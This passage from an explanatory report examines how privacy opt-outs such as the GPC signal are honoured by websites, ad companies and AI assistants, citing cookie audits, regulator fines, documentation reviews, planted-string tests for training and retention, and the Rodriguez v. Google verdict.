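Not all of these failures are violations. California lets a company keep receiving data after an opt-out if it acts only as the website's service provider. Because the contracts that establish this role are private, Aziz and Wilson could not tell which of the remaining pixels were lawful.

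The privacy firm webXray ran a simpler test in March 2026, scanning 7,634 sites once with GPC on and once with it off. According to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*, webXray calculated each company's failure rate by dividing the number of advertising cookies set with GPC on by the number set with it off. The rate was 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. Like the AI-on session, the scan with GPC off provides a baseline, in this case the number of cookies the signal could have prevented.

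All three companies disputed the results. Microsoft told The Markup, for *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026), that it opts users out of sharing data for personalised advertising but needs some cookies for "operational purposes". The objection is reasonable in principle, because a cookie lets a company recognise a browser but does not prove that the company sold or shared anything. It is less convincing here, because webXray describes the cookie at issue as a one-year advertising tracker. For Meta, webXray found instead that the tracking code the company gives to websites never checks for the signal.

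webXray sells access to its full data and has an interest in striking results. It also scanned each site only once in each condition, which gives no measure of how much cookie counts vary between two identical visits. Such variation should largely cancel out over thousands of sites, but it makes the result for any one site unreliable.

Regulators have acted on failures of this kind. CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) describes cookie controls that "did not work properly" and a web form for privacy requests that had no effect on online trackers. Alongside the Hertz decision, CalPrivacy announced that the clothing retailer Filson had to stop sharing data with advertising technology companies until it could certify that it met detailed requirements. De La Torre notes that in the Polaris case the agency counted at least five violations for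 each affected visit, because some trackers made the visitor's browser send data to additional companies.

### How far the results carry over to AI assistants

The failure rates for websites do not apply to built-in assistants. A website has to pass a refusal on to many advertising companies, and it can get lost at each step. A built-in assistant often runs on its maker's own servers, so a refusal has fewer places to get lost. But failures are harder to observe in an assistant, because it can process mail that is already on a server without any outward sign, while anyone with the right tools can see a browser load a tracking pixel. Assistants may therefore ignore refusals less often than websites do, but those failures may take longer to find.

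Under the rule in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), GPC opts a person out of the sale and sharing of data. An assistant that summarises mail on its maker's servers might do neither, so the signal might not cover it. From January 2027 browsers in California must offer a signal of this kind, and people who turn it on could easily assume that it also covers the browser's AI features.

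The lost refusals are more relevant to assistants that pass work to other companies' software. In another of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, an agent researched a phone on eight technology publishers' websites and sent the user's privacy preference with each request. The publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging the requests, but the model supplier's own log hardly changed, so a tester who checked only the publishers would have concluded that the preference was respected.

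Kochar and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of 30 AI assistants and agent platforms in October 2026. They found an opt-out from the sale or sharing of data for advertising in 14 of the 29 products where it was relevant, and an opt-out from human review in 6 of 30. The documentation stated the default for only 40% of the settings and actions they found. They did not test whether any control worked, but their findings show that a tester would often have no opt-out to test, or would not know whether a setting starts on or off.

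### Checking promises about retention and training

Once data reaches a server, a test on the user's machine can't show whether the company deleted it or trained a model on it. Planting strings in a private mailbox can help a little. If a later model could complete a string that existed nowhere else, that would be strong evidence of training. Failure to complete it wouldn't rule out training, because models seldom repeat a text they have seen once. To check retention, people in the EU can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them and look for their strings, but they depend on the company to search all its systems.

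A contract gives a customer a legal claim if the company breaks its promise, but it doesn't show that the company keeps that promise. CalPrivacy evidently does not consider a signed contract enough, since it ordered Federal Express to configure its trackers to follow the instructions in its contracts. The exceptions to a company's promises also need careful reading. Kochar and colleagues found that OpenAI may keep deleted chats beyond its usual 30 days to meet legal obligations, and that Google keeps prompts and answers from its Gemini service for developers for 55 days to detect abuse. Even with Gemini's activity setting off, a person who sends feedback gives Google the last 24 hours of their chats, which it may use to improve Gemini.

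An independent auditor can look inside the system, but only within a scope the company has agreed to. Apple's Private Cloud Compute has a SOC 3 report, a public summary of an outside examination of a company's controls. Chung and Badhe point out that the report covers only provisioning (preparing servers for use), not how the AI service behaves. A user who read "independently audited" might reasonably assume that someone had checked whether requests are deleted. NCC Group and Trail of Bits examined Google's and Meta's private clouds much more closely, but their findings apply only to the versions they reviewed.

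Regulators can demand information that a company would not give a private tester. In July 2026, according to the law firm Willkie (2026), CalPrivacy was auditing gig-work platforms to check whether they honour privacy rights over data such as workers' locations and communications. The audit is meant to produce fixes that the platforms agree to. Regulators could audit AI assistants in a similar way by planting messages in test accounts, refusing processing or deleting the messages, and then requiring the maker to search its logs and training data for them. The search could reveal stored copies or use in training that a contract or network recording would not show.

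Lawsuits can make internal documents public, though slowly. In *Rodriguez v. Google*, filed in 2020, users alleged that Google kept collecting data from their apps after they turned off the Web & App Activity setting. The plaintiffs used internal communications and surveys to argue that Google was misleading users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial*. Google replied that it had told users it would still collect anonymised data.

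The jury sided with the users in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms* puts the number of people affected at 98 million, so the $425.7 million award comes to a little over $4 each. The judge upheld the verdict in January 2026 but refused to make Google hand over its profits, Bloomberg Law reported in *Google Stuck With $425.7 Million Verdict in Privacy-Switch Case* (2026). He rejected Google's second challenge in late August, according to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026).

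The users in *Rodriguez* could point to data that Google collected even though they had turned off a switch meant to prevent it. The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google*, the dismissed case over Gemini in Gmail, had no such example. A planted string that appeared in an assistant's answer after a refusal would be one, although a court could still ask what harm resulted.
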